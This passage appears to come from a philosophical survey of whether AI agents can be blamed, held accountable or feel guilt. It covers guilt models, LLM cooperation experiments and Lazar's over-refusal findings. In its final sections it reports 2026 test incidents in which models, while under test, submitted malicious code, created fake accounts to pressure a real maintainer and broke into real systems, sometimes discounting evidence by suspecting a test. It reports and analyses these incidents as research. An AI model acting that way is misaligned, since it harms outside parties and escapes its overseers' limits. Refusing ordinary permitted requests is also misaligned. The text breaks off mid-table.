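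Blame could change a machine's behaviour, either because a supervisor reviews the complaints and reprograms it or because it learns from them directly. Altehenger and Menges think a well-designed machine might even respond better than people do, since it would not suffer from weakness of will or try to shift the blame. This looks optimistic for language models, because in the experiments on releasing promises, a small model would acknowledge that a booking had been called off and then make it anyway.

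Blame can also start a conversation about what went wrong. In 2024 Altehenger and Menges doubted that an AI system could take part in one, because it could not explain or justify its decisions. But they pointed out that people still discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders and Nazis. Such conversations help the living understand what was wrong and avoid repeating it, and a conversation about a machine could do the same. Similarly, people can stand up for themselves by protesting against a dictator who will never hear of it.

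Blame also signals the blamer's values. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Even if the robot doesn't understand her, a diner who angrily objects shows everyone in the room that she condemns racism, and shows the customers who are still waiting that she is on their side.

Finally, blame helps people to manage their relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is, roughly, to recognise that they have damaged a relationship and to change one's attitude to them accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system in place of the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Its most important duty is to draw up the staff plan. After working well for a long time, it starts to prioritise bargain-hunting over the plan, and the household begins to quarrel. The system's owners stop relying on it and order another.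 Altehenger and Menges compare the owners to donors who give less to a charity that has misused their money.

All this gives us only a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons can outweigh. For example, blaming the machine might distract people from a company that is at fault. Blaming someone who is not blameworthy is also usually unfair, because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges reply that blame isn't unfair in this way if its target can't be hurt.

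Altehenger and Menges argue persuasively that blame is useful, but some of its functions hardly depend on what the target is like. A diner could signal her opposition to racism just as well by objecting to a sign on the door. The owners of a leaking boiler also stop relying on it and replace it, but nobody would call that blame. Altehenger and Menges can exclude the boiler because they consider only systems with beliefs and goals, and the relationships they describe require a party that can make decisions, but toddlers and dogs also meet these conditions.

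### Giving an account and accepting a remedy

Blame between adults often does depend on the target's response. Dana would want to know what happened, question the explanation, and get something put right. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what a software agent would need in order to take part in such a process, either by giving an account or by demanding one. Drawing on research into human organisations, they divide the process into three phases:

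- Information: the agent reports what it did.
- Debate: the other party asks questions, and the agent explains and defends its conduct.
- Judgment: the other party reaches a verdict and decides on any sanction or remedy. A remedy might correct the error, compensate the victims or prevent a repetition.

They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot reaches a disaster zone hours late, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks why it did not take the direct route. It replies that it gave way to a robot rescuing casualties and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot cites a norm that allows such requests only if the mission is urgent and the map is at least a day old. The mission was urgent, but the map was two hours old. The operator reduces the limit to one hour for all the robots, sends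 a large drone with the missing supplies, and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so that they can fly more often. A few days later, several of those drones break down. The operator then has to answer to a supervisor, who finds that the operator never asked a technician about the risks.

The supply robot seems to have done nothing wrong, since it followed the norm it had. Its account was still useful because it showed that the norm was bad. Cranefield and Oren note that a remedy can be appropriate even when nobody is liable, so this kind of accountability doesn't depend on blame.

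To take part, an agent would need to do more than follow norms. It would have to record what it knew at each decision, which options it considered, why it chose one, and what happened next. Since no human could read the whole record, it would have to select the parts that answer the question. In the debate, it would have to answer "why" questions and "what if" questions about how things could have gone differently. It would then have to adopt new norms or plans as a remedy.

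An agent that demands accounts from others must also judge when it is worth doing so. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport, a passenger has no complaint about a trip of 25 minutes, even if 20 was possible. If the trip takes 31 minutes, her right to complain may depend on whether she missed her flight. An agent that started an inquiry after every small failure would waste time, and if each inquiry added a new rule, the rules would soon become a burden too. Cranefield and Oren present most of this as a research agenda. They credit earlier work by Matteo Baldoni and colleagues with a practical method for the information phase, but that method is designed for agents that share a view of their task.

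None of these abilities obviously requires feelings, but an agent can go through the process insincerely. Champagne cites roboticists who found that the parts of a robot that produce the most trusted explanations need not be the parts that make it good at its task. Dana's assistant might produce a plausible reason for never sending the booking request even if it had kept no record of why. A record made at the time would help to prevent this. *Should Care Robots Answer?* also makes sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards part of moral answerability, and a record could not guarantee either of them.

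### Being held responsible and being responsible

Champagne argues that treating a machine as responsible can't make it so. He imagines a tourist whom Chinese officials arrest for spying. When they ask him where a secret briefcase is, he says he doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television reports that he refuses to cooperate, and over a billion people blame him. He is still innocent and still doesn't know where the briefcase is. Champagne says that if people's attitudes could make a robot responsible, all that blame should give the tourist the knowledge he lacks.

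The example refutes only a crude version of the practice view, the claim that anyone whom a community blames is thereby blameworthy. Tigard doubts that many theorists hold this version, and places most of them somewhere between the idea that responsibility is a fact about the agent and the idea that our responses create it. A follower of Strawson can say that the practice of blame has its own standards, that "He didn't do it" is the most basic defence under them, and that the billion people have therefore made a mistake by those standards.

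But applying those standards requires facts about the agent, such as what the tourist knew, what he did and whether he meant any harm. For the assistant, the relevant facts are whether it had the information that Dana was relying on the room, whether it could have taken her interests into account, and whether its failure showed indifference to her. The more careful version of the practice view therefore still requires examining the machine's states, and can only help to decide which of them matter.

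People could change the standards so that a machine qualified more easily. They would presumably do so because it was useful, but usefulness alone doesn't seem to be a good enough reason. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should then hold infants responsible too, if that had social value. Even if we did, a baby who pulled a lamp off a table would not have disregarded anyone.

Another of Champagne's examples suggests that practice can nevertheless create some kinds of responsibility. A woman in Quebec worked as a nurse in a hospital for 20 years, until officials discovered she was an impostor. Champagne takes the reaction to show that people care whether someone really is a nurse, not only whether she does the job well. But being a nurse depends partly on having a licence, a status that an institution grants. If the authorities had granted her one, she would have been a nurse, even though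 her skills would have been the same.

Social practice can create duties to explain and to compensate. If Dana's office adopted a rule that the assistant must account for every missed booking, the assistant would become answerable within the office. But no rule could determine whether the assistant had disregarded Dana.

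## Must a responsible agent be able to feel guilt?

Suppose a human assistant had promised Dana the large room and then forgotten to book it. Dana would expect her to feel bad, and an apology without guilt might annoy Dana more than no apology. Some philosophers think this expectation is central to blame, and conclude that an agent that could never feel guilty could not be accountable to anyone. Others think it is enough for the agent to have some state that functions as guilt does in people.

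### What guilt consists of

If the human assistant felt guilty, she would judge that she had wronged Dana, feel pained by it, and want to put things right, perhaps by ringing the client to explain.

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) distinguishes guilt from shame. A person feels guilty for having told a lie, but ashamed of being a liar. Guilt pushes people to repair the damage, while shame makes them want to hide, so an ashamed assistant might avoid Dana in the corridor. Regret is broader than either because it doesn't require a wrong. The assistant could regret the loss of the client even if a server failure had made the booking impossible.

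A norm-aware agent can have something like the judgement, by recording that it owed Dana a room by Thursday and didn't provide one. A further norm can stand in for the urge, by requiring an agent that breaks a promise to tell the person it made the promise to and offer a substitute. But the agent can do all this without minding what it did. For example, the delivery agent just records a fine, subtracts it from its score and plans the next trip.

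An agent may have more than a record of its wrongdoing even if it doesn't feel guilt. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account of caring, an agent that intrinsically wanted Dana not to be let down would have a frustrated desire once it let her down, whether or not the frustration felt like anything. This is one reason to distinguish felt guilt, the painful experience of having done wrong, from functional guilt. Functional guilt is an internal state that has guilt's effects, such as prompting repair and changed behaviour, whether or not it hurts.

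### Deserving to feel guilty

The main argument that accountability requires felt guilt goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent is accountable for a wrong only if it is blameworthy for it.
2. To be blameworthy, in the sense that matters for accountability, is to deserve to feel guilty.
3. Guilt is painful, so an agent that feels nothing can't feel guilty.
4. An agent can't deserve to feel what it is unable to feel.
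5. So an agent that feels nothing is not accountable for what it does.

"Deserve" has a strict meaning here. McKenna (2019) explains in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* that a blameworthy person deserves blame just because of how she acted, regardless of any good the blame might do.

Randolph Clarke and Andreas Carlsson both defend versions of the second step. *Blame, Deserved Guilt, and Harms to Standing* notes that Carlsson applies it to accountability but not to attributability. Carlsson's *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* starts from the popular idea that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Some writers now doubt this because people seem blameworthy for attitudes and thoughtless omissions they don't control. Carlsson defends the idea, in Science Norway's summary, by arguing that guilt always involves pain, that to blame someone is to subject them to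 that pain, and that nobody deserves pain for something beyond their control.

This defence is hard to apply to machines because, as Altehenger and Menges point out, the pain of blame can't make blame unfair to a target that can't feel it. Carlsson could answer that to be blameworthy is just to deserve that pain, so a machine that can't feel it can't be blameworthy. But this answer depends mostly on his definition, and someone who thinks machines can be blameworthy will want a reason to accept that definition.

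In *Deserving to Suffer*, Portmore argues that wrongdoers owe it to the people they have wronged to hold themselves accountable, to show them proper regard, and to appreciate the significance of what they did. He thinks they can't do these things without feeling guilt, which he defines as the unpleasant experience of appreciating one's apparent culpability. If he is right, an assistant that found Dana another room and wrote her an excellent apology, but felt no guilt, would still owe her something. But Semler's zombie, which knows it did wrong, can explain why and offers compensation, seems to do much of what Portmore asks. Portmore has to say that the zombie doesn't really *appreciate* what it did, which returns us to the dispute about whether understanding includes feeling.

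Other philosophers reject the second step. They think blameworthy people often deserve to feel guilty, but that blaming someone doesn't presuppose that they deserve to. Dana might blame a colleague for taking the last of the coffee without thinking that he deserves to suffer, even slightly.

The fourth step is also open to doubt, since people often deserve things they can't have. A composer who died unknown deserved applause that he never heard. A defender of the step can reply that the composer could at least have enjoyed applause, whereas a machine without feelings could never feel guilty. Fazeli (2026) argues in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* that wrongdoers become less blameworthy as they receive the moral harm they deserve, even if they are long dead. This gives another reason to doubt the step, because the dead feel nothing, so if they can receive deserved harm, it need not be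 a feeling. However, unlike a machine without feelings, these wrongdoers could feel when they were alive.

### Punishing what cannot suffer

In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow argues from punishment instead of guilt. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, quotes his central example, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow thinks that in this case nobody would be a proper target of punishment:

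- The programmers would not be, if they took reasonable care and warned that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets.
- The commanding officer would not be, if the aircraft really chose its own targets.
- The aircraft would not be, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow allows that an advanced machine might have desires that people could frustrate by confining or destroying it, but he denies that this would be punishment. Punishment requires suffering that is morally compelling, in the sense that we would feel we had done something terrible if the one we punished turned out to be innocent. Engineers who scrapped the wrong aircraft would presumably regret the expense but not feel they had done something terrible to the aircraft. And if they did build an aircraft whose suffering was morally compelling, they would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid sending beings that matter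 into danger.

As an argument about responsibility, this depends on a close link between being responsible and being a proper target of punishment. Sparrow asserts the link, but it has many exceptions in ordinary life. For example, people blame friends for breaking promises even when nobody should punish them for it. The argument also requires less of a machine than Carlsson's does, because a machine that felt physical pain but no guilt would meet the requirement.

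People don't reliably share Sparrow's intuition either. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a small humanoid robot told people that it had let a runaway trolley kill four people when it could have diverted the trolley to kill one. The robot admitted that it had done wrong, with or without a display of emotion. In two online studies, people seemed readier to punish an unemotional robot than to blame it, and their willingness to punish had more to do with its apparent lack of feeling than with its apparent ability to think and plan. In a laboratory study with the robot in the room, people were unwilling to punish or blame it. People's reactions don't settle what a robot deserves, but the online results are the opposite of what one would expect if people saw suffering as a precondition for punishment.

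### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the closest human comparison. As people usually describe them, they can say which acts are wrong but feel little or no guilt. Suppose Conrad charms a widow out of her savings, knows that this is wrong and is simply pleased with the result. If he is incapable of guilt, the argument from deserved guilt implies that he isn't accountable. Most people would find that hard to accept, because a lack of remorse usually makes a wrongdoer seem worse.

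Someone who accepts the argument can say that the cruelty is attributable to Conrad, and that society may protect itself from him, but that he doesn't deserve resentment. They could instead say that Conrad deserves to feel guilty even though he can't, but that gives up the fourth step and, with it, the quick argument for excusing machines. They might try to excuse machines anyway by pointing out that Conrad can at least suffer in other ways, but then the argument depends on the capacity to suffer rather than on guilt.

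Sparrow's argument, by contrast, implies that Conrad is a proper target of punishment, because prison would make him miserable and locking him up for a crime he didn't commit would seriously wrong him. The two arguments lead to the same conclusion about the aircraft but opposite conclusions about the psychopath, which suggests that they rest on different ideas of what responsibility is.

Real psychopaths are a less clear test case than Conrad. A lack of remorse or guilt is only one of the 20 items on Robert Hare's checklist, which clinicians use to assess psychopathy, so a person can reach the usual threshold while still feeling some guilt. Many psychopaths are also impulsive, which raises separate doubts about their control. So even if some psychopaths are less than fully accountable, their lack of guilt may not be the reason. A third possibility is that someone like Conrad doesn't really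 understand why it is wrong to rob the widow, and that his lack of guilt is a symptom of this.

### Guilt as error correction

Cogley thinks a machine could deserve blame without feeling anything. Robots that work among people can't rely on fixed rules, because human behaviour is too varied, and they will sometimes make moral mistakes. They therefore need a way to learn from criticism, as people do. Cogley calls the state that would allow this "machine guilt". It has three elements:

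- a representation that the robot did something wrong;
- a representation of how serious the wrong was;
- a mechanism by which these lead the robot to change how it evaluates the acts open to it.

Machine guilt doesn't require consciousness or pain. In Cogley's version of Sparrow's example, the aircraft attacked because another enemy unit had recently faked a surrender and killed friendly troops. If officers condemned the attack, machine guilt would lead the aircraft to treat the next white flag as a stronger reason to hold fire, despite the earlier trick.

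Cogley holds that a wrongdoer deserves blame when the psychological functions of blame fit that wrongdoer. One function is to judge the act wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge that it was wrong. Both functions fit a robot that can act wrongly, respond to criticism and report that it is revising its values. This kind of desert is weaker than Carlsson's, since a wrongdoer can deserve blame in this sense without deserving any pain.

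We can then restate Sparrow's objection as the claim that nothing done to such a robot would count as punishment. Cogley concedes that the word doesn't apply, and instead uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He argues that if we punish people to deter others, restore trust or teach a lesson, we may have the same reasons to punish* robots. Robots would not need the pain of guilt to learn, as people may. Cogley regards the wish to see wrongdoers suffer as morally suspect anyway, though retributivists will object that he has confused justice with sadism.

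Cogley also admits that engineers could design a robot to revise its values as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. A message could then teach the robot anything that punishing* it could. Punishment* might still reassure the victims' side that someone took the deaths seriously, but that benefit depends on how people see the robot.

Machine guilt may also be too easy to have. Even the spam filter that discards a job offer registers an error, measures its size and adjusts when its user corrects it. Cogley can reply that the filter represents a mistake but not a *wrong*. He would be right, but then the error correction adds little unless the robot already has moral concepts, and Rodogno would deny that it could have them without moral emotions. A robot that had both moral concepts and machine guilt would be better placed than Conrad in at least one respect, because blame would change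 how it values people and not only what it thinks it can get away with.

Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, defends the related claim that sophisticated machines without consciousness could still be fitting objects of reactive attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern. But resenting someone seems to involve demanding an acknowledgement from them, whereas a father can love a newborn who can't respond to any demand. Antill's conclusion also concerns moral patients, not moral agents. It counts against Cogley's supposition that robots that can't feel pain would not be moral patients. If such robots could matter morally, destroying one to express condemnation would be harder to justify.

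### Why guilt might spread

Computer scientists have studied functional guilt with evolutionary game theory, in which agents play a game repeatedly and tend to copy whoever scores best. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes a model that Han and Luís Moniz Pereira built with colleagues in 2017. Each agent counts its offences. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent must relieve its guilt by apologising or punishing itself, which lowers its score.

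Cimpeanu and colleagues simplify this so that an agent either never feels guilty or feels guilty after a single offence. The agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both gain 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gains 2 and the other loses 1. A guilt-prone agent that can reform defects in the first round, pays a guilt cost g, and cooperates from then on. Some guilt-prone agents feel guilty whatever their partner feels, while "social" ones feel guilty only if their partner does too. Leaving out any cost of finding out what a partner feels, the rules give these totals:

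| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two guiltless defectors | 0 | 0 |
| Two reforming agents | 9 − g | 9 − g |
| Reforming agent (non-social) and guiltless defector | −9 − g | 18 |
| Reforming agent (social) and guiltless defector | 0 | 0 |
| Reforming agent and one that feels guilty but keeps defecting | −9 − g | 18 − 10g |

If g is 1, two reforming agents finish with 8 points each, while two guiltless defectors finish with 0. But a reforming agent that feels guilty regardless of its partner loses 10 points against a guiltless defector, which gains 18. The social version avoids this loss by defecting as long as its partner shows no guilt.

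Guilt must also take enough points from an agent to make reforming worthwhile. An agent that loses points to guilt in every round but keeps defecting scores 18 − 10g against a reforming partner. When g is 0.5, it scores 13, compared with 8.5 if it reforms. When g is 2, it scores −2, compared with 7. The two options are equal at g = 1, and reforming is better above that level. However, agents that cooperate from the start then have an advantage over reforming agents because they never lose points to guilt. They replace the reforming agents, and guiltless defectors then exploit them. In simulations where every agent can meet every other, social guilt is therefore most common when g is close to 1, provided that agents lose few points by detecting guilt in others. Non-social guilt doesn't spread at all.

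The results change when agents meet only their neighbours. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, guilt-prone agents form clusters and protect one another. With the payoffs above and a low cost of detecting guilt, social guilt dominated when g was between about 1 and 8. Some non-social guilt also survived, and it did better in networks where a few agents have many connections.

The model helps explain why guilt might be useful, but it doesn't require agents to feel anything. The "pain" is a deduction from a score, and the results would be the same if it were a fine that agents imposed on themselves. The kind of guilt that spreads most easily is also morally odd, because it depends on the other party feeling guilty too. A woman who steals from a thief should feel guilty even if he feels no remorse.

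### Emotions as numbers in a decision

Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, use simulated emotions to help an agent decide whether to obey a norm in the first place. Their agent plans driving routes for a man who likes to show off his fast new car. It learns that drivers must slow down in an area where heavy rain is likely. It rates three considerations from −1 to 1 and takes the average:

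- Self-interest: −0.9, because the man wants to drive through the area fast.
- The expected fine: +0.25, because fines there are low.
- Emotions: +1, from the shame of breaking the rule and the fear of an accident.

The average is (−0.9 + 0.25 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.12. This is just above the agent's threshold of 0.1, so it decides to comply. Without the emotions, the average would be about −0.33, and the agent would deliberately plan to break the rule.

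Shame and fear change the agent's decision here, but neither involves much emotion. The value for shame is the importance of the rule, as rated by the traffic authority. The agent puts the chance of an accident at 25%, but because it considers only one consequence, the probability cancels out of the formula for fear. A one-in-a-million chance would produce the same maximum fear. Criado and colleagues say they want software that makes decisions as its user would, and aren't trying to build emotional agents. The shame in the calculation is therefore a forecast of how the driver would feel.

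### Telling a language model that it feels guilty

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave simulated guilt to language models. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. Even in the scarcest condition, all four could have survived on fair shares of the battery.

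The researchers tested the guilt system on two of the worst-behaved models, both now old. Tapping the grid raised a number they called cortisol. Once it was high enough, the agent's next input included a message that it felt strong guilt, followed by "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake." A second number triggered messages of satisfaction when the agent cooperated. With both in place, the share of turns in which the agent tapped the grid under scarcity fell from 69% to 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-72B. Some agents apologised and gave power to others.

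Much of this improvement may have come from moral instruction of any kind. When Mohammadi and Yavari put similar moral and emotional instructions in the prompt from the start, Gemini's violations under scarcity averaged 8.5 per run, compared with 8.2 under the guilt system. When power was plentiful, the instructions worked better for Gemini, with 2.7 violations against 4.8. The guilt system was clearly better only for Qwen under scarcity, with 6.9 violations against 20.8. Adding a memory of past guilt reduced Qwen's violations to 3.9.

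Mohammadi and Yavari stress that nobody instructed the agents to make amends, but a message about an impulse to rectify a mistake comes close to an instruction. Reading "You feel guilty" on a card doesn't make a person feel guilty, and the change in the models' behaviour doesn't show that they felt guilty. The change is better evidence of functional guilt, although a few lines of code outside the model performed most of that function by determining what counted as wrong and when the model was told about it.

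The models given only the prompt sometimes produced plans to break the rule and make up for it later. In those cases, they treated guilt as an acceptable consequence of breaking the rule, much as the delivery agent treats a fine.

### Apologising without changing

A good test of functional guilt is whether an apology goes with a change in behaviour. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) collected 8,640 records of two copies of a language model in a Prisoner's Dilemma, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told each copy how both had supposedly just played and asked whether it wanted to apologise. After seeing each other's answers, the copies chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

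GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely otherwise. After defecting against a cooperative partner and apologising, they cooperated in about 96% and 99% of cases respectively. Claude apologised less consistently, but in the same situation it cooperated more often when it had apologised (73% of cases) than when it hadn't (41%).

Mistral's apologies did not reliably predict whether it would cooperate. After both players had defected, it cooperated in 49% of cases if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. It also apologised when it was the victim. In the 30 trials of this kind with no earlier history, both copies apologised and then both defected.

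In 480 of the records, an apologising model could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of the 30 trials in which it alone had defected, and both copies then cooperated every time. Mistral took on points in all 30 of its trials but cooperated in only 18. Claude took on points in 14, and both copies cooperated afterwards in just 3 of those, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it only apologised. So an apology was not a reliable sign of change even when the model took on points as well.

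The researchers assigned the earlier moves, so the models were apologising for things they hadn't done. The models also chose whether to apologise, so the figures don't show that apologising caused anything. The study does show that a model can apologise without changing its behaviour, or change its behaviour without apologising. The pattern in GPT-5.5 and Gemini looks more like functional guilt, because they apologised for their own supposed defections and then stopped defecting. But a model that had only learned how a polite player behaves would do the same.

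### Which senses of responsibility need guilt

Attributability needs neither felt nor functional guilt. Conrad's fraud expresses his greed even if he never feels guilty or repays the money, and the same is true of Tesber, the taxi that cared only about profit. Answerability doesn't need guilt either, because people also answer for acts that were right. If Dana asks why the assistant gave her room to paramedics, it may have a good justification and nothing to feel guilty about. To be answerable, the assistant does need to recognise when a criticism of its reasons is sound, which is part of the judgement in guilt but involves no pain or urge to repair.

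Accountability is harder because philosophers use the term in more than one sense. If it means that others can fittingly demand that a wrongdoer admit the wrong, make amends and do better, then an agent needs the capacity for functional guilt. Without it, such demands could work only as threats or instructions. If accountability also means deserving to suffer for the wrong, it requires felt guilt, or at least the ability to suffer. Carlsson and Portmore give reasons to think that wrongdoers who can feel guilty often should, but much weaker reasons to excuse an agent that cannot feel guilt but understands the wrong, treats it as a reason to make amends, and changes.

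Dana might still want the assistant to feel sorry. If it can't, she misses something a human colleague could have given her, but her disappointment doesn't excuse the assistant. Conrad's position is less certain than it first seemed. If he can treat the widow's loss as a reason to repay her, he can be accountable without feeling guilty. If he can see her demand only as a threat to his freedom, he lacks functional guilt too, as the delivery agent does.

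## Do present AI agents act for moral reasons?

To treat someone's loss as a reason to make amends, an agent must be able to treat it as a reason at all. Researchers can test whether language-model agents do this by returning an agent to the middle of a task, adding or removing a morally important fact, and seeing whether its conduct changes. Much of the best evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which agents did things their developers had not wanted.

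### How a language model learns norms

An agent written in N-2APL keeps its norms in a list that a programmer can read and edit. A language model has no such list and instead acquires its norms in training, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of human text. The text includes advice columns, court judgments and arguments about who was in the wrong, so the model learns a lot about what people consider right. The text also includes plenty of bad moral reasoning. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2026) treats it as an open question why models nevertheless learn so much good moral reasoning.

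The developer then shapes the model's conduct with further training, using some mixture of these:

- Examples: the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models.
- Feedback: the model answers questions or carries out tasks, people or programs score the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
- Written principles: the developer writes a document on how the model should behave and why. A model uses the document to criticise, revise or score answers, which then serve as training material. Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

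When an assistant declines to read out a colleague's private messages, it usually does so because training has made declining the likely response, not because it has looked up a rule. An office can put rules in the assistant's prompt, but how much they affect its response also depends on its training.

One popular account, which Lazar's research partly supports, is that the first stage of training enables the model to play a vast number of characters, and the later stages make one of them dominant. A norm would then be more like a character trait than an entry in a list. Nobody can read a model's norms directly, so developers have to infer them from what it does. Training can also teach norms that nobody intended, for example when a scoring program gives full marks to work that breaks the rules.

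### What would count as evidence

Suppose the assistant declines to forward an employee's medical note to her whole team. It may be responding to her interest in privacy, or it may decline to forward anything containing the word "medical". Four questions help distinguish these explanations. Does the assistant recognise that forwarding the note would wrong her? Does that recognition stop it from forwarding the note? Would it forward the note if she asked it to? And would it also protect her privacy in a case unlike those in its training, such as a request to forward a photograph of her outside a clinic?

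A reasons-responsive agent would pass all four tests most of the time. Lazar calls the ability to recognise and understand reasons analytical competence, and the disposition to act on them practical competence. An agent can have either without the other. A moral philosopher may know what she owes her mother but never ring her, while a kind man may do the right thing without being able to explain why.

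### Recognising moral reasons

The best models now do well on written moral cases. In 2025 Lazar's group gave models and people twelve short cases and asked them to pick out the morally relevant facts, connect these with reasons and argue for a conclusion. Judges who didn't know which answers came from models rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's, although the models did less well when the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases. A later test used 1,000 cases and buried the relevant facts in chat transcripts and other distractions, but the models picked out much the same facts as before. Lazar admits that this test may be too easy, though one very small model did badly on it.

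The group also re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 cases for which philosophers had written marking criteria. The best models had scored only about 60% to 70%, but nobody knew how people would have scored. When Lazar and Menghang Zhu had models write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had, the models scored as high as 89%. Part of the original shortfall also came from ambiguity in the philosophers' criteria.

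Still, someone who writes up a case has already picked out many of the facts that matter. If the case says that the client uses a wheelchair, the writer chose that fact from everything else that was going on in the office that morning. An agent in the middle of a long task has to notice such facts for itself.

Models do worse when they have to tell whether a reason is present or absent. In another of Lazar's studies, users asked for help to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. Helping would have harmed nobody. The study also included control cases where refusing was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, and xAI's Grok was about equally willing to help in all of them. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better. A model that refuses whether or not a rule deserves respect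 can't be refusing *because* the rule deserves respect. Lazar blames the way developers train these models and thinks the models are capable of better.

He also tested whether models' values are coherent. His group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the one below. One ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. When asked directly, the models ordered the rungs correctly about 97% of the time. The researchers then made them choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent agent should prefer a higher rung at least as often as a lower one. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure, compared with 10% for a model that had completed only the first stage of training. They seemed more coherent on subjects close to those in their later training. If that pattern holds, a model's good judgement on familiar problems does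 not reliably predict how it will act on unfamiliar ones.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

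In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. During a long task, the system periodically replaces the record of the work so far with a summary, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue while another program simulated the responses, so that nothing reached the outside world. In others they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

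With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. So a plain prohibition usually stopped the model, even though the facts that would justify it had not. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes somewhat similar behaviour by GPT-6 Astra in separate AISI simulations. GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an outside party in 29.2% of runs, often after recognising the limits of its task, but did so far less when the researchers stated that anything not listed was off limits.

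When the models attacked, they may often not have considered the harm until someone asked about it. Their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Failing to notice a reason would be different from weakness of will, the natural comparison, in which someone notices a reason but doesn't act on it, as when a man knows he shouldn't drive home drunk and drives anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the model's moral training carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

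The models may also have attacked because they suspected a test. The reruns were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as fictional was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a test too often. Suspicion can also discourage an attack. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its conduct.

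Six of the seven models often attacked in conditions where they called the attack harmful, but they differed a good deal. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Language models therefore need not all share this failure.

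### Excusable ignorance or recklessness

A demolition worker who harms someone inside a building has an excuse if his foreman told him it was empty. The excuse is weaker if he heard voices and decided they must be coming from a radio. He is negligent if it never occurred to him to check, and reckless if he suspected that people were inside and swung the wrecking ball anyway.

Anthropic investigated four incidents of roughly this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, Claude models were doing a hacking exercise and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real systems. In July, Anthropic said the incidents looked more like operational failures, because the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that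 they had been reckless.

The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence as coming from real systems in about 1% of its actions. At one point it reasoned that uploading to the real library would be unacceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the library was fake, but it never tested this systematically.

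Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. The figure later fell close to zero, though the model kept receiving evidence that the systems were real. If the model was ignorant by then, it had become so after committing to its plan, and Holly Smith's account does not excuse that sort of ignorance.

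Anthropic then changed the evidence and reran parts of the incidents:

| Model | Change | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Almost none: it went beyond its task in about 45% of runs either way |
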